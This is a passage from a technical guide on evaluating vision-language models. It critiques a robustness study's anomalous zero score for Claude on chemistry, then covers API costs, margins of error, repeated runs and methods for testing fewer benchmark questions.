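| ChemVLM-8B | 15.22% | 18.75% | 6.52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 10.87% | 12.23% | 18.61% |

Claude got every clean question wrong but did better when parts of the questions were missing. Rehman and Shafique argue that the zero score shows neither a programming error nor a general weakness in chemistry. They got the same result in repeated runs, and Claude scored 58.51% on their other chemistry set, ScienceQA. They cite earlier reports that Claude models fail at certain symbol-manipulation tasks and react to prompts that look like benchmarks, but they name no single cause and leave the question to later work.

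Repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a faulty procedure, because the same parser or output limit could produce a zero every time. Difficulty alone is not a good explanation either, because even random guessing would very probably get some questions right. Rehman and Shafique do not give the number of questions, but all the clean scores fit a total of 46. For example, 21.74% is 10 of 46. If each question had four options and one right answer, random guessing would get all 46 wrong with a probability of 0.75⁴⁶, or about twice in a million. Guessing is harder on some of the questions, which have several right letters and count a reply only if it names exactly the right set. If half the questions were like this, random guessing would still score zero only about three times in 10,000.

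Results from the full exam benchmark, which covers three subjects and includes numerical questions, also make the score of zero doubtful. The project's leaderboard, *mmJEE-Eval*, lists the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.6% there, while BRUCE reports 6.52% for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and attributes this partly to poor performance in chemistry. The two tests use different questions and prompts, but these differences are hardly enough to explain such large gaps.

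The results of the two experiments also conflict. Four corruptions at four severities on 46 questions make 736 replies, so 0.82% corresponds to 6 right answers. A quarter of those replies were about images cropped to the centre. Even if all 6 right answers came from that quarter, Claude would have scored only 3.3% on those images, compared with 13.59% on images cropped from one side. The experiments may have differed in something other than the loss of image content, such as the prompt, the parser or the output limit.

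The output limit is a plausible suspect. Rehman and Shafique kept it the same throughout but do not state it. A model that works through a chemistry problem before answering could run out of space on a complete question, and give a quick guess when half the question is missing. Guessing would score about 16% if half of the questions had several right letters, which is close to Claude's 13.59%. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model's own maximum as 128,000 tokens, so any tight limit would have come from the study. This remains a guess until someone looks at the replies. A reader would want to see:

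- the 46 raw replies to the clean questions, with the reason each one ended
- the output limit in tokens, and the number of replies that reached it
- the prompts and parsing code for both experiments
- the list of questions, since mmJEE-Eval should contain well over 100 English multiple-choice questions in chemistry.

The settings for Claude need checking too. The study fixed the temperature at zero wherever a model allowed it, but OpenRouter notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports that setting. A no-image control would also show whether LLaVA gave the same answers whatever the image showed. That would explain why its average score under corruption equals its clean score to two decimal places on both other question sets.

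BRUCE combines its measurements into a fragility index, where lower is better. The index averages four parts: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the model's answers, and a weighted share of answers that turned from right to wrong. For models that give no confidence, it leaves out the calibration part and averages the other three. Scores with and without the calibration part are not directly comparable, although Rehman and Shafique say they are, because two models with the same values on the other three parts can get different scores. If those values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, a model with a calibration change of 0.04 gets 0.64 ÷ 4 = 0.16, while a model that gives no confidence gets 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20.

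This could affect the ranking. On ScienceQA, GPT-4.1 has an index of 0.100 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B has 0.073. If GPT-4.1's figure is an average of three parts, a fourth part near zero would lower it to about 0.075. Rehman and Shafique report that other weightings gave very similar results, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.99, but none of the alternatives they list drops calibration for every model. For Claude on the exam questions, the first part of the index requires dividing by a clean accuracy of zero, and they do not explain how they got the printed value of 0.298.

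Finally, the models may not all have answered the same questions. On ScienceQA, the other models' clean scores are consistent with 94 items, but no whole number of correct answers out of 94 gives Gemini's 58.00%, while 29 out of 50 does. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the other models' scores are consistent with 540 items, and Gemini's 32.00% with 16 correct out of 50. A score of 58% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the 50 may have been easier or harder than the rest. To compare Gemini with the others fairly, Rehman and Shafique would have to rescore every model on the 50 questions Gemini answered, which they can do without querying the models again if they kept the item-level results.

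## Setting the budget: price per call, number of questions and repeats

Second runs, no-image controls and repeated check rounds make an evaluation more trustworthy, but each adds calls. Before deciding how many calls to make, the team needs to know what each one costs and how much precision it gets for the money.

### The cost of a call

For a model behind an API, the total cost is:

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + retries + hosting

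Services quote prices per million tokens and charge for reasoning as output, even when they hide the reasoning. Grading costs cover a judge model or paid human graders. Retry costs include cut-off replies, which services normally bill even though the team has to ask again. Hosting costs are the rent for the GPUs that run an open-weight model.

Suppose model A costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and an average call uses 1,600 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.016 and the output $0.150, so a call costs $0.166.

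One pass over the 1,000 clean questions costs $166. If the team also applies ten corruptions at three severities to every image, the total rises to 31,000 calls and $5,146 for model A alone, well over its $3,000 budget. Using only 200 items in each corrupted condition reduces this to 7,000 calls and $1,162. This assumes the 200 items are chosen at random, though a team can sometimes choose a better subset.

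Output accounts for 90% of the price of a call, so using small images saves little money. An image of 1792 by 1344 pixels, which takes 3,072 tokens on Claude, would raise the price only to about $0.18. Even the no-image control costs about $0.15 per call if the model reasons for as long as it does with the image.

### Prices and discounts in late 2026

The illustrative prices are for Claude Fable 5.1 and come from Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Newer models cost less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of the year, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The table applies these prices to the same 1,600 and 3,000 tokens.

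| Model | Input and output price per million | One call | 7,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (illustrative) | $10 and $50 | $0.166 | $1,162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $0.133 | $930 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra at half price | $4 and $20 | $0.066 | $465 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.033 | $232 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 and $3.75 | $0.012 | $87 |

Evaluators rarely need immediate replies, so delayed processing is the easiest discount to use. With batch processing, they upload many requests at once and collect the replies later. Anthropic charges half price for batches on every Claude model in its own API. OpenAI also has half-price rates, and it discounts eligible background requests by 30% for a two-hour completion window and 40% for an eight-hour window.

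The disadvantage of batches is that the team no longer controls the order of the calls. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on coding problems through batch APIs. They did not know the order in which the services processed the requests, so they could not check whether a model had drifted during the test. They also received no response to five requests to one model, so they dropped the affected coding problem for all 16 models to keep the comparison fair. A team that uses batches should put the clean and corrupted versions of each image in the same batch, and submit the batches for A and B at the same time.

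Caching saves much less on questions about a single image. The service stores the beginning of a prompt after processing it and charges less when a later prompt begins the same way. On GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a million tokens costs $10 and reusing them costs $0.40, compared with the normal input price of $8. In an ordinary pass every image is new, so there is almost nothing to reuse. If the team sends one question with its image five times, caching reduces the cost by only 7%, from $0.664 to $0.619, because the output is still charged at full price.

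### How long the models reason

The number of output tokens is the hardest part of the formula to predict. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard for the exam-style image benchmark, lists an average of 3,560 tokens per question for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4,800 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11,140 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's price per token is 30% of Fable's, but because Sonnet uses more tokens, a question costs about 70% as much if most of those tokens are output.

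Vals AI does not state whether these counts include the input. If they do, the illustrative total of 4,600 tokens is close to Fable's. If they don't, a call to model A with 4,800 output tokens would cost $0.256.

The reasoning setting can change output length far more than the choice of model does. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra produced 92,200 output tokens on the whole benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*. That is about 54 per question if the test had the same 1,700 questions as the Vals AI version. On an index of mostly longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at its low setting and $3.26 at its maximum, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 had the same token prices and reached the same score, but it cost $7.63 per task because its output was almost three times as long.

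A team should therefore run a pilot. Fifty questions, each asked with a clean image and with a heavily corrupted one, cost about $17 on model A. The team should budget from the mean reply length, not the median, because a few very long replies can make up much of the bill. The output limit sets the maximum cost of a call. At 16,384 tokens, the limit Vals AI set for reasoning models, a call to A costs at most $0.835 and 7,000 calls at most $5,846. A spending cap on the account protects the team if the pilot underestimated the cost.

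### A budget for the three models

Suppose model B has the prices of GPT-6.2 Sol and the same token counts as A. For model C, the team rents a GPU at $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses for Nvidia's H100. If C generates 1,500 tokens per second while answering many questions at once, all 31,000 replies take about 17 hours, so the team can afford the full design for this model.

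| Expense | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, clean images and 30 corrupted conditions | 7,000 calls | $1,162 |
| B, the same | 7,000 calls | $232 |
| Second clean pass, A and B | 2,000 calls | $199 |
| No-image control on 200 questions, A and B | 400 calls | $36 |
| Three rounds of the check set, A and B (200 output tokens each) | 1,500 calls | $23 |
| Retries, 5% of the above | | $83 |
| GPU for C, including set-up | 20 hours | $50 |
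| Human grades for 1,200 free-form replies, at $25 an hour | 6.7 hours | $167 |
| Total | | $1,952 |

This leaves $1,048. The team should keep it until the pilot is done, because replies 50% longer than planned would add $525 to the first row alone. If the lengths are as expected and A's owner offers a half-price batch service, the team can use 400 items per corrupted condition for $1,079, which is less than 200 items cost at full price.

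### Standard errors and paired comparison

A score on 1,000 questions would be slightly different on another 1,000 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool and calculates how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole pool. The typical distance is the standard error. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is:

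standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of error of 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

For two models tested on separate samples, the squared standard errors add up. If both score about 80% on 1,000 questions each, their difference has a margin of 3.5 points. The margin is usually smaller when both answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and its difficulty cancels out in the difference. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then matter:

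paired margin ≈ 1.96 × √(share of items on which the two results differ ÷ n)

If models A and B differ on 20% of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is 2.8 points. Suppose only A is right on 115 questions and only B on 85. A then leads by 3 points, and the paired interval of 0.2 to 5.8 excludes a tie. If each model had answered a different sample of questions, the interval for the same lead would be −0.5 to 6.5.

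The same formula applies when comparing one model's accuracy on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. If blur changes whether the answer is right on 10% of 200 items, the drop in accuracy has a margin of 4.4 points. The table gives the margin, in points, for other cases.

| Items | 5% differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
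| 500 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Comparing the robustness of two models is harder, because both drops are uncertain. If model A loses 8 points under blur and model B loses 12, each with a margin of 4.4, the 4-point difference has a margin of about 6.2, assuming the two drops are independent. With 200 items, the team can detect a large drop in one model but often cannot tell which of two models withstands a given corruption better.

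The margin is also smaller than the difference a test can reliably detect. If the true difference equals the margin, the measured one will fall below it about half the time and the team will miss it. Miller gives a formula for planning the number of questions. With one reply per question, the number needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time is approximately:

n = 7.85 × share of items that differ ÷ (difference to detect)²

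The team would need about 1,740 questions to detect a 3-point difference between A and B when they differ on 20% of the questions. Its 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 4-point difference, and 200 items are enough to detect a 6.3-point drop if results change on 10% of them.

### Repeated runs

Asking the same question again averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but it doesn't make up for having few questions. With K runs of each of n questions:

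variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Repeats helped less in coding. Zhou and colleagues ran 99 problems five times for each of 16 models and two prompts, for 15,840 runs. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed for 79.7% of problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable. They used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and repeats would probably help more at a higher temperature.

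New questions are a better use of the budget while the team still has unused ones. If image questions behaved like these coding problems, a second run of the same 200 questions would narrow the interval by about 6%, while 200 additional questions would narrow it by 29% for the same money. Repeats become worthwhile when questions are expensive to produce. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the best number of runs is about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of the cost of a new question to the cost of a call. If a new image question cost $5 to write and check, and a call cost $0.166, the best number would be about three.

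Repeats can help more when the team compares models, because pairing their answers by question removes much of the variance between questions but none of the variance between runs. In Miller's 198-question example, the smallest reliably detectable difference falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when both models answer each question ten times. Using ten times as many questions, each answered once, would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

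The second clean pass in the team's budget also shows how often results change by chance. Suppose that blur changes the result on 10% of items, but 6% change between two runs on the *same* clean images. Most of the changes under blur may then have nothing to do with blur. Chance changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out on average in the accuracy drop, but they inflate any measure that counts only changes from right to wrong, such as the one in BRUCE's fragility index.

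If model C answers without reasoning first, the team can score the probability it assigns to the right letter, which removes the randomness between runs without repeats. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute because it changes the measurement and, as Miller shows, can triple the variance between questions.

### Several versions of one image

A common error is to count every reply as an independent observation. When Zhou and colleagues did this with five runs of each problem, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With a correct calculation, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

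The same problem occurs when several questions share a source. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Questions about the same photograph, questions about frames from the same video and translations of the same exam question all need this correction.

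Corrupted images are an extreme case. If the team uses the same 200 photographs in all 30 conditions, it gets 6,000 replies about 200 photographs. The standard error of the average accuracy grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of replies per photograph and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 replies and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 4.6. At 80% accuracy, the margin is then 4.7 points instead of the 1.0 that 6,000 independent replies would give. If the team spreads the 6,000 calls evenly over all 1,000 photographs, each appears six times and the margin falls to 2.1 points at no extra cost.

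Spreading the calls means that blur and noise affect different photographs, so part of any difference between their scores may come from the photographs. A team should spread the calls if it mainly wants the average over all corruptions, and reuse the same photographs if it wants to rank the corruptions. Either way, all models should get the same photographs. To calculate the margin, the team can draw photographs at random with replacement, keeping all replies about each one together, and recompute the result. It can repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

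### Many comparisons and small samples

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons, as it does with repeated rounds of checks. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found that comparing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false winner 19% of the time. On real data from six small models and 1,497 shared text questions, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three still did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

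The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Three models in 30 corrupted conditions give 90 drops to test, so each would be tested at 0.056%, and the margin for 200 items, 10% of which change, would grow from 4.4 to 7.7 points. Holm's method is less strict. It tests the clearest result at 5% ÷ 90, the next at 5% ÷ 89 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

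It is better to make fewer comparisons. Before it starts, the team could name six main ones, comparing each of the three pairs of models on clean accuracy and on the average drop. The correction then raises the margin for clean accuracy from 2.8 to only 3.7 points, and the team can present the 90 separate drops as exploratory. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies Holm's method to every comparison made, including those a user might leave out of the paper. The library also handles related questions and can be used to plan sample sizes.

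The usual formulas fail on small samples. If a model answers all 25 of the map questions correctly, the standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Wilson's interval gives 87% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues cite a paper by Bowyer and others showing that standard intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks, and that paper's title puts the minimum for using them at a few hundred questions.

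For paired results, the number of items that changed matters more than the total number of items. Suppose that, among 200 items, blur turns nine right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. The drop of 3.5 points exceeds the usual margin of 3.2, but an exact test does not rule out chance at the 5% level, because 11 coin tosses have a 6.5% chance of splitting at least as unevenly as nine to two.

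### What published evaluations have cost

Reasoning models made testing much more expensive, even on ordinary question sets. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, paid $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 to run GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. o1 produced 44 million tokens and GPT-4o produced 5.5 million.

Agents cost even more. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, with software called a scaffold that lets it use tools such as a web browser. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL, compares agents by accuracy and cost. Hugging Face reports that HAL's 21,730 single-task runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. The cost of one pass through GAIA, a multimodal benchmark for general assistants, ranged from $7.80 to $2,829.

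Token prices explain part of this range. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The number of steps matters too, because an agent usually resends its whole history at each step. If each of 30 steps adds a screenshot of 1,500 tokens, the agent sends 697,500 input tokens in total, although the screenshots contain only 45,000. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, this input costs $6.98 without caching and about $0.73 with it. Caching therefore matters far more for agents than for single image questions. The $2,829 for GAIA excludes any savings from caching.

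Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 555 business software tasks. Claude Opus 5 cost $191 and passed 82.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $16.12 and passed 83.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $4.77 and passed 80.7%. With 555 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between two scores, treated as separate samples, is about 4.5 points, so the scores alone do not show which model is better. These costs exclude the simulated users and the judge model, which a team repeating the test would also have to pay for.

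*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 benchmark runs at about $46,000. The paper uses HAL's own data, so it is not an independent reproduction of HAL's costs, as Hugging Face calls it. Its total is higher than HAL's earlier one because HAL had since added runs.

Most of these figures are for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats matter more for agents than for image questions, because people who rely on an agent need it to succeed every time. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. That 25% would be under 2% if every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run,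 so agents evidently complete some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

The price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, according to Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. A team that waited would save money but would be testing last year's abilities. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely tests of the newest models may cost millions of dollars a year.

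### Why agent tests are harder to shorten

On ordinary question sets, evaluators can often drop most of the questions and keep nearly the same model ranking. Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in compute for HELM, a large collection of text benchmarks. For agent benchmarks, the best reported reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold.

Agent benchmarks are hard to shrink, partly because they have few tasks to begin with. SWE-bench Verified Mini, a coding benchmark in HAL, has 50, which is too few for a hundredfold cut. At 50% accuracy, its margin of error is already 14 points either way. Agent tasks are also long, so each remaining task is still expensive, and an agent's result can change between attempts because a web page fails to load or an early step goes wrong.

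If model A runs in one scaffold and model B in another, adding more tasks will not show how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later version of HAL's data, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, because the cost of testing left many combinations untried. A team with a small budget should run all its models in the same scaffold before paying for more tasks.

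### Sharing item-level results

Many groups pay to run the same models on the same questions because earlier testers published only averages. The next team needs item-level results to make question-by-question comparisons with its own results and to check how the earlier team scored the replies. MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, had published six models' answers to all 12,032 questions, so Mandujano Reyes could compare those models without making any new calls.

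For the team with $3,000, a usable record of A's answers on a public benchmark would save the $166 for a clean pass. The team could then test only B and C and still make paired comparisons, as long as the record is complete enough to show that the conditions match its own. Even then, old results on clean inputs are a poor baseline for new results on corrupted inputs, because the service may have changed in between.

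A common format makes results easier to reuse. Hugging Face describes Every Eval Ever, an EvalEval Coalition project that provides a standard layout for results, software that checks that results follow it, and converters for the logs of common testing tools. By Hugging Face's own figures, using each result twice would halve the cost of agent benchmarks, while the best method of shortening them cuts it by up to 71%. These figures do not support its claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all shortening methods combined. The claim is stronger for benchmarks that require training a model, because nobody has found a general way to shorten these benchmarks.

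Teams can share results without exposing private questions. Zhou and colleagues released a table of passes and failures with problem identifiers, but not the programs that the models wrote. Readers can use such a table to recalculate every margin and paired comparison, but not to check the scoring. The team can release a similar table for its 1,000 image questions and add the tokens and cost of each call. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators publish what their tests cost, which would also help the next team plan its budget.

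## Testing fewer questions without losing the answer

Testing model A on only 200 random questions per corrupted condition saves most of the cost of the full design but widens the margins of error. The team would lose less precision if it could find 200 questions that predict the full score better than random ones. Most methods for finding them rely on source models, which are models already tested on every question in the benchmark.

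A shorter test can work because many questions overlap. If nearly every source model that can read one bar chart can also read another, a new model's answer to one largely predicts its answer to the other. Ling and colleagues' survey cites studies of widely used text benchmarks in which fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. They found no percentage that is safe in every case, because the overlap depends on the models tested and on whether the evaluator needs a score or a ranking.

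An evaluator has to decide how to choose the questions and how to turn the answers into an estimate of the full score. These are the main options:

| Approach | What the evaluator needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified sample | the questions, sorted by type for stratifying | an unlucky draw |
| Representative questions | item-level results of source models | the new model behaves differently |
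| Prediction of untested questions | the same, usually from many source models | the prediction does not carry over to the new model |
| Adaptive selection | usually the same, plus time to test in rounds | each model answers different questions |
| Early stopping | a stopping rule fixed in advance | close models use up the whole budget |

### Random and stratified samples

With a random sample, the average over the tested questions is the estimate of the full score. If the team only wants to know what A would have scored on these 1,000 questions, its margin is narrower than the usual one by a factor of:

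√((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of questions in the benchmark and n is the number tested. At 80% accuracy, 200 questions give a margin of 5.0 points instead of 5.5. The 5.5-point margin still applies to claims about new questions of the same kind.

A stratified sample fixes the share of each type of question. Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions about charts, 300 about documents and 200 about maps, and the team draws 100, 60 and 40 of them at random. If model A answers 90% of the chart questions, 80% of the document questions and 50% of the map questions correctly, stratifying narrows the margin of error slightly, by about 7%, without adding questions, because the sample can no longer contain too many chart questions by chance.

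### Anchor Points

Anchor Points, a method from 2024, replaces each group of similar questions with one representative. It has four steps:

1. For each question, list the source models' results, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With five source models, a question might have the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. Sort questions with similar lists into groups, using a standard clustering algorithm such as K-means. A test with 100 questions needs 100 groups.
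3. From each group, pick the question closest to the group's centre as its anchor.
4. Test the new model on the anchors, and count each anchor in proportion to the size of its group.

Suppose 1,000 questions form three groups of 500, 300 and 200, each represented by one anchor question. A model that gets the first and third anchors right and the second wrong receives an estimate of 70%. With 100 groups the estimate is less crude, but changing the answer to the anchor of a 40-question group still moves it by 4 points.

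*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compared this method with several others on seven text benchmarks. With 30 source models and 10% of the questions, its typical error (root-mean-square) was 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a random sample of the same size. Different sets of source models also produced quite different anchors. The same kind of anchors gave much better predictions when weighted by a regression instead of by group size, so the weighting is a large part of the problem.

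### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. Each question also has a discrimination a, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The common two-parameter version is:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

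When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The evaluator first estimates a and b for every question from the source models' results. The evaluator then tests the new model on a few questions and finds the ability value that best fits its answers.

Suppose a benchmark has five questions, all with a = 1. The new model correctly answers the questions with difficulties −1 and 0 and gets the one with difficulty 2 wrong. If its ability were 1, these three results would have a combined probability of 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.47. The probability would be 0.32 for an ability of 0 and 0.42 for an ability of 2. It is highest for an ability of about 1.24, which is the model's estimated ability.

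The two untested questions have difficulties of 1 and −2, so the formula gives probabilities of 0.56 and 0.96 that the model would answer them correctly. The estimated full score is (2 + 0.56 + 0.96) ÷ 5, or 70%. A widely used method called tinyBenchmarks averages such predictions with a score from anchor questions.

The weak point is estimating a and b. According to Ling and colleagues, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the estimates became unstable with few source models or models of similar ability, and that this distorted the rankings from short tests. The DatologyAI Team avoided the method when they built DatBench. They argue in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* that a stable fit usually requires results from hundreds of varied models, which hardly anyone has for images.

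A single ability score is also too crude to describe a model that reads charts well but maps badly. Multidimensional versions give each model several ability scores and each question a weight for each ability, but they require estimating even more numbers.

### Regression on selected questions

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary statistical prediction. They first choose the question whose results are most informative about the source models' full scores. They then add questions one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest ratio of information about the full score to overlap with the questions already chosen. For example, they leave out a second chart question that the same models get right, because it adds little information.

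A regression then learns how to combine the answers. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it might find:

predicted score = 25 + 20 × (question 1) + 15 × (question 2) + …

A penalty keeps the weights small, since there are usually more questions than source models to learn from. The best version for right-or-wrong questions also weights pairs of questions, so getting both right can add more or less than 35 points.

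With 30 source models and 10% of the questions, the typical error in predicted scores was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for random sampling and 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks. It was also 1.9 in a similar test on new models from a family not represented among the source models. With only 15 source models, the method did not reliably identify the informative questions, and tinyBenchmarks predicted scores more accurately.

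The chosen questions tend to be of medium difficulty, so they suit a limited range of models. A model much stronger than the source models may answer all of them correctly, and the regression has no training data linking that result to a score on the full benchmark.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A random sample can protect an evaluator against bad predictions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed one way to do this in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), and Bowyer and colleagues tested it. The evaluator draws questions at random and runs the new model on them. A regression on these questions then learns to predict the new model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question. Finally, the evaluator applies it to the questions that the model has not answered:

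corrected score = average on tested questions + share untested × (average prediction for untested questions − average prediction for tested questions)

Suppose A answers 78% of 200 random questions correctly. The predictions average 78% for those 200 and 74% for the other 800, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the full set. The corrected score is 78 + 0.8 × (74 − 78), or 74.8%. If the predictions were 10 points too high on every question, the error would cancel in the subtraction. If the source models' results did not help predict A's answers, the predictions would hardly vary and the estimate would stay close to 78%.

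The team can apply the same idea to corrupted images without source models by using A's clean results as the predictions. Suppose A scores 82% on all 1,000 clean images. On the 200 images that the team also blurs, A scores 85% clean and 77% blurred. A's estimated score if all 1,000 images were blurred is 82 + (77 − 85), or 74%. If blurring turned 18 right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, the margin for these 1,000 questions is 3.8 points. The blurred answers alone would give a margin above 5 points.

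### Adaptive selection and early stopping

In an adaptive test, the evaluator chooses each question in the light of the answers so far. With item response theory, the usual choice is the question with the most information about the model's ability:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of a right answer. For the model with an ability of 1.24, the question with difficulty 1 gives 0.25 and the question with difficulty −2 gives 0.04. The model will almost certainly answer the easy question correctly, so asking it is nearly a waste of money.

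Ling and colleagues describe AutoJudger, an adaptive method for evaluating multimodal models. An agent picks questions based on their content and earlier models' results, and the method uses item response theory to estimate the tested model's ability from its answers. Evaluators have to count the agent's calls as part of the cost.

Questions also differ in price. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks to build the WILD dataset. With GPT-4o, a question from a set about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. They therefore divided each question's information by the average number of tokens the source models needed for it. For example, a question with an information value of 0.15 that takes 1,500 tokens provides more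 information per token than one with 0.25 that takes 6,000.

One system estimates several abilities for each model and uses them to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks that the model has not attempted. After 16 adaptively chosen questions, the average error was below 7 points. Considering token use when choosing questions reduced the tokens needed to reach this accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens, regardless of how informative they were, did not work well.

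This is a large percentage saving, but 119,000 tokens cost less than $6 at model A's output price. With an average error of nearly 7 points, the method would also miss a 3-point difference between A and B. It is more useful for a rough profile of many models, or when each question starts a long agent task. The main analysis left out reasoning models because their token use is harder to predict, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

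Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. A test that picks one question at a time cannot use half-price batches, so it has to skip more than half of the questions before it saves any money. If A and B answer different questions, the team loses the paired comparison. Sending questions in a few large rounds restores the batch discount but not the paired comparison.

The team could save money through early stopping, testing A and C on 200 questions at a time until one is clearly ahead. Flash-HELM, one of the methods in the survey, tests a model on increasingly large random samples until its leaderboard tier is clear.

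The team must set the stopping rule in advance. If it compares two equally good models at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% level each time, it will declare a false winner in about 14% of tests. Using a 1% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false winner at 5% or less. Other methods, such as CELEUS, compute intervals that remain valid however often the team checks the results.

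Stopping early saves few questions when two models are close. If their accuracies are 1 point apart and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, it takes about 15,700 questions to detect the gap reliably. After 1,000 questions, the comparison would usually still be unresolved.

### Results on image benchmarks

Random sampling is hard to beat on image benchmarks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on 70 benchmarks, 16 of them multimodal. The table gives the average absolute error in points on the multimodal benchmarks for different shares of the questions.

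| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.30 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| BestRand | 3.83 | 2.61 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 4.21 | 2.88 | 2.11 | 1.36 |
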